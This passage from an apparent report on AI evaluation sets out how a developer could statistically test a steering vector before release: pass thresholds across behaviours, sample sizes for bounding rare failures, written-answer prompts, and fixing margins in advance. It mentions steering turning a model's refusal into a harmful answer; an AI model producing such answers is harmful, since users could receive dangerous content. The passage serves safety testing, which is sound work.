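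The number of behaviours also affects how much testing is needed. If the developer accepts a vector only when every behaviour passes, checking more behaviours makes a harmless vector less likely to be accepted, without making a harmful one more likely to be. If ten behaviours vary independently, a harmless vector with an 80% chance of passing on each has only an 11% chance of passing on all ten, while one with a 98% chance on each has about an 82% chance. A developer could reserve the narrow margin for a few safety behaviours and allow wider margins for style.

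A passing average can still include rare but serious failures, so the developer needs a separate limit on how often steering turns a refusal into a harmful answer. If that happens on none of 384 suitable prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 prompts with no failures. The test prompts should require written answers, because Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that steering does to a model's writing.

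The developer should choose the margins before seeing any results and run the test on the exact model and steering strength that users will get, with prompts like theirs. If the vector fails, the developer can weaken it or try one of the methods for narrowing it, but should test each new version on fresh prompts. Otherwise, after enough attempts, some version will pass by luck.
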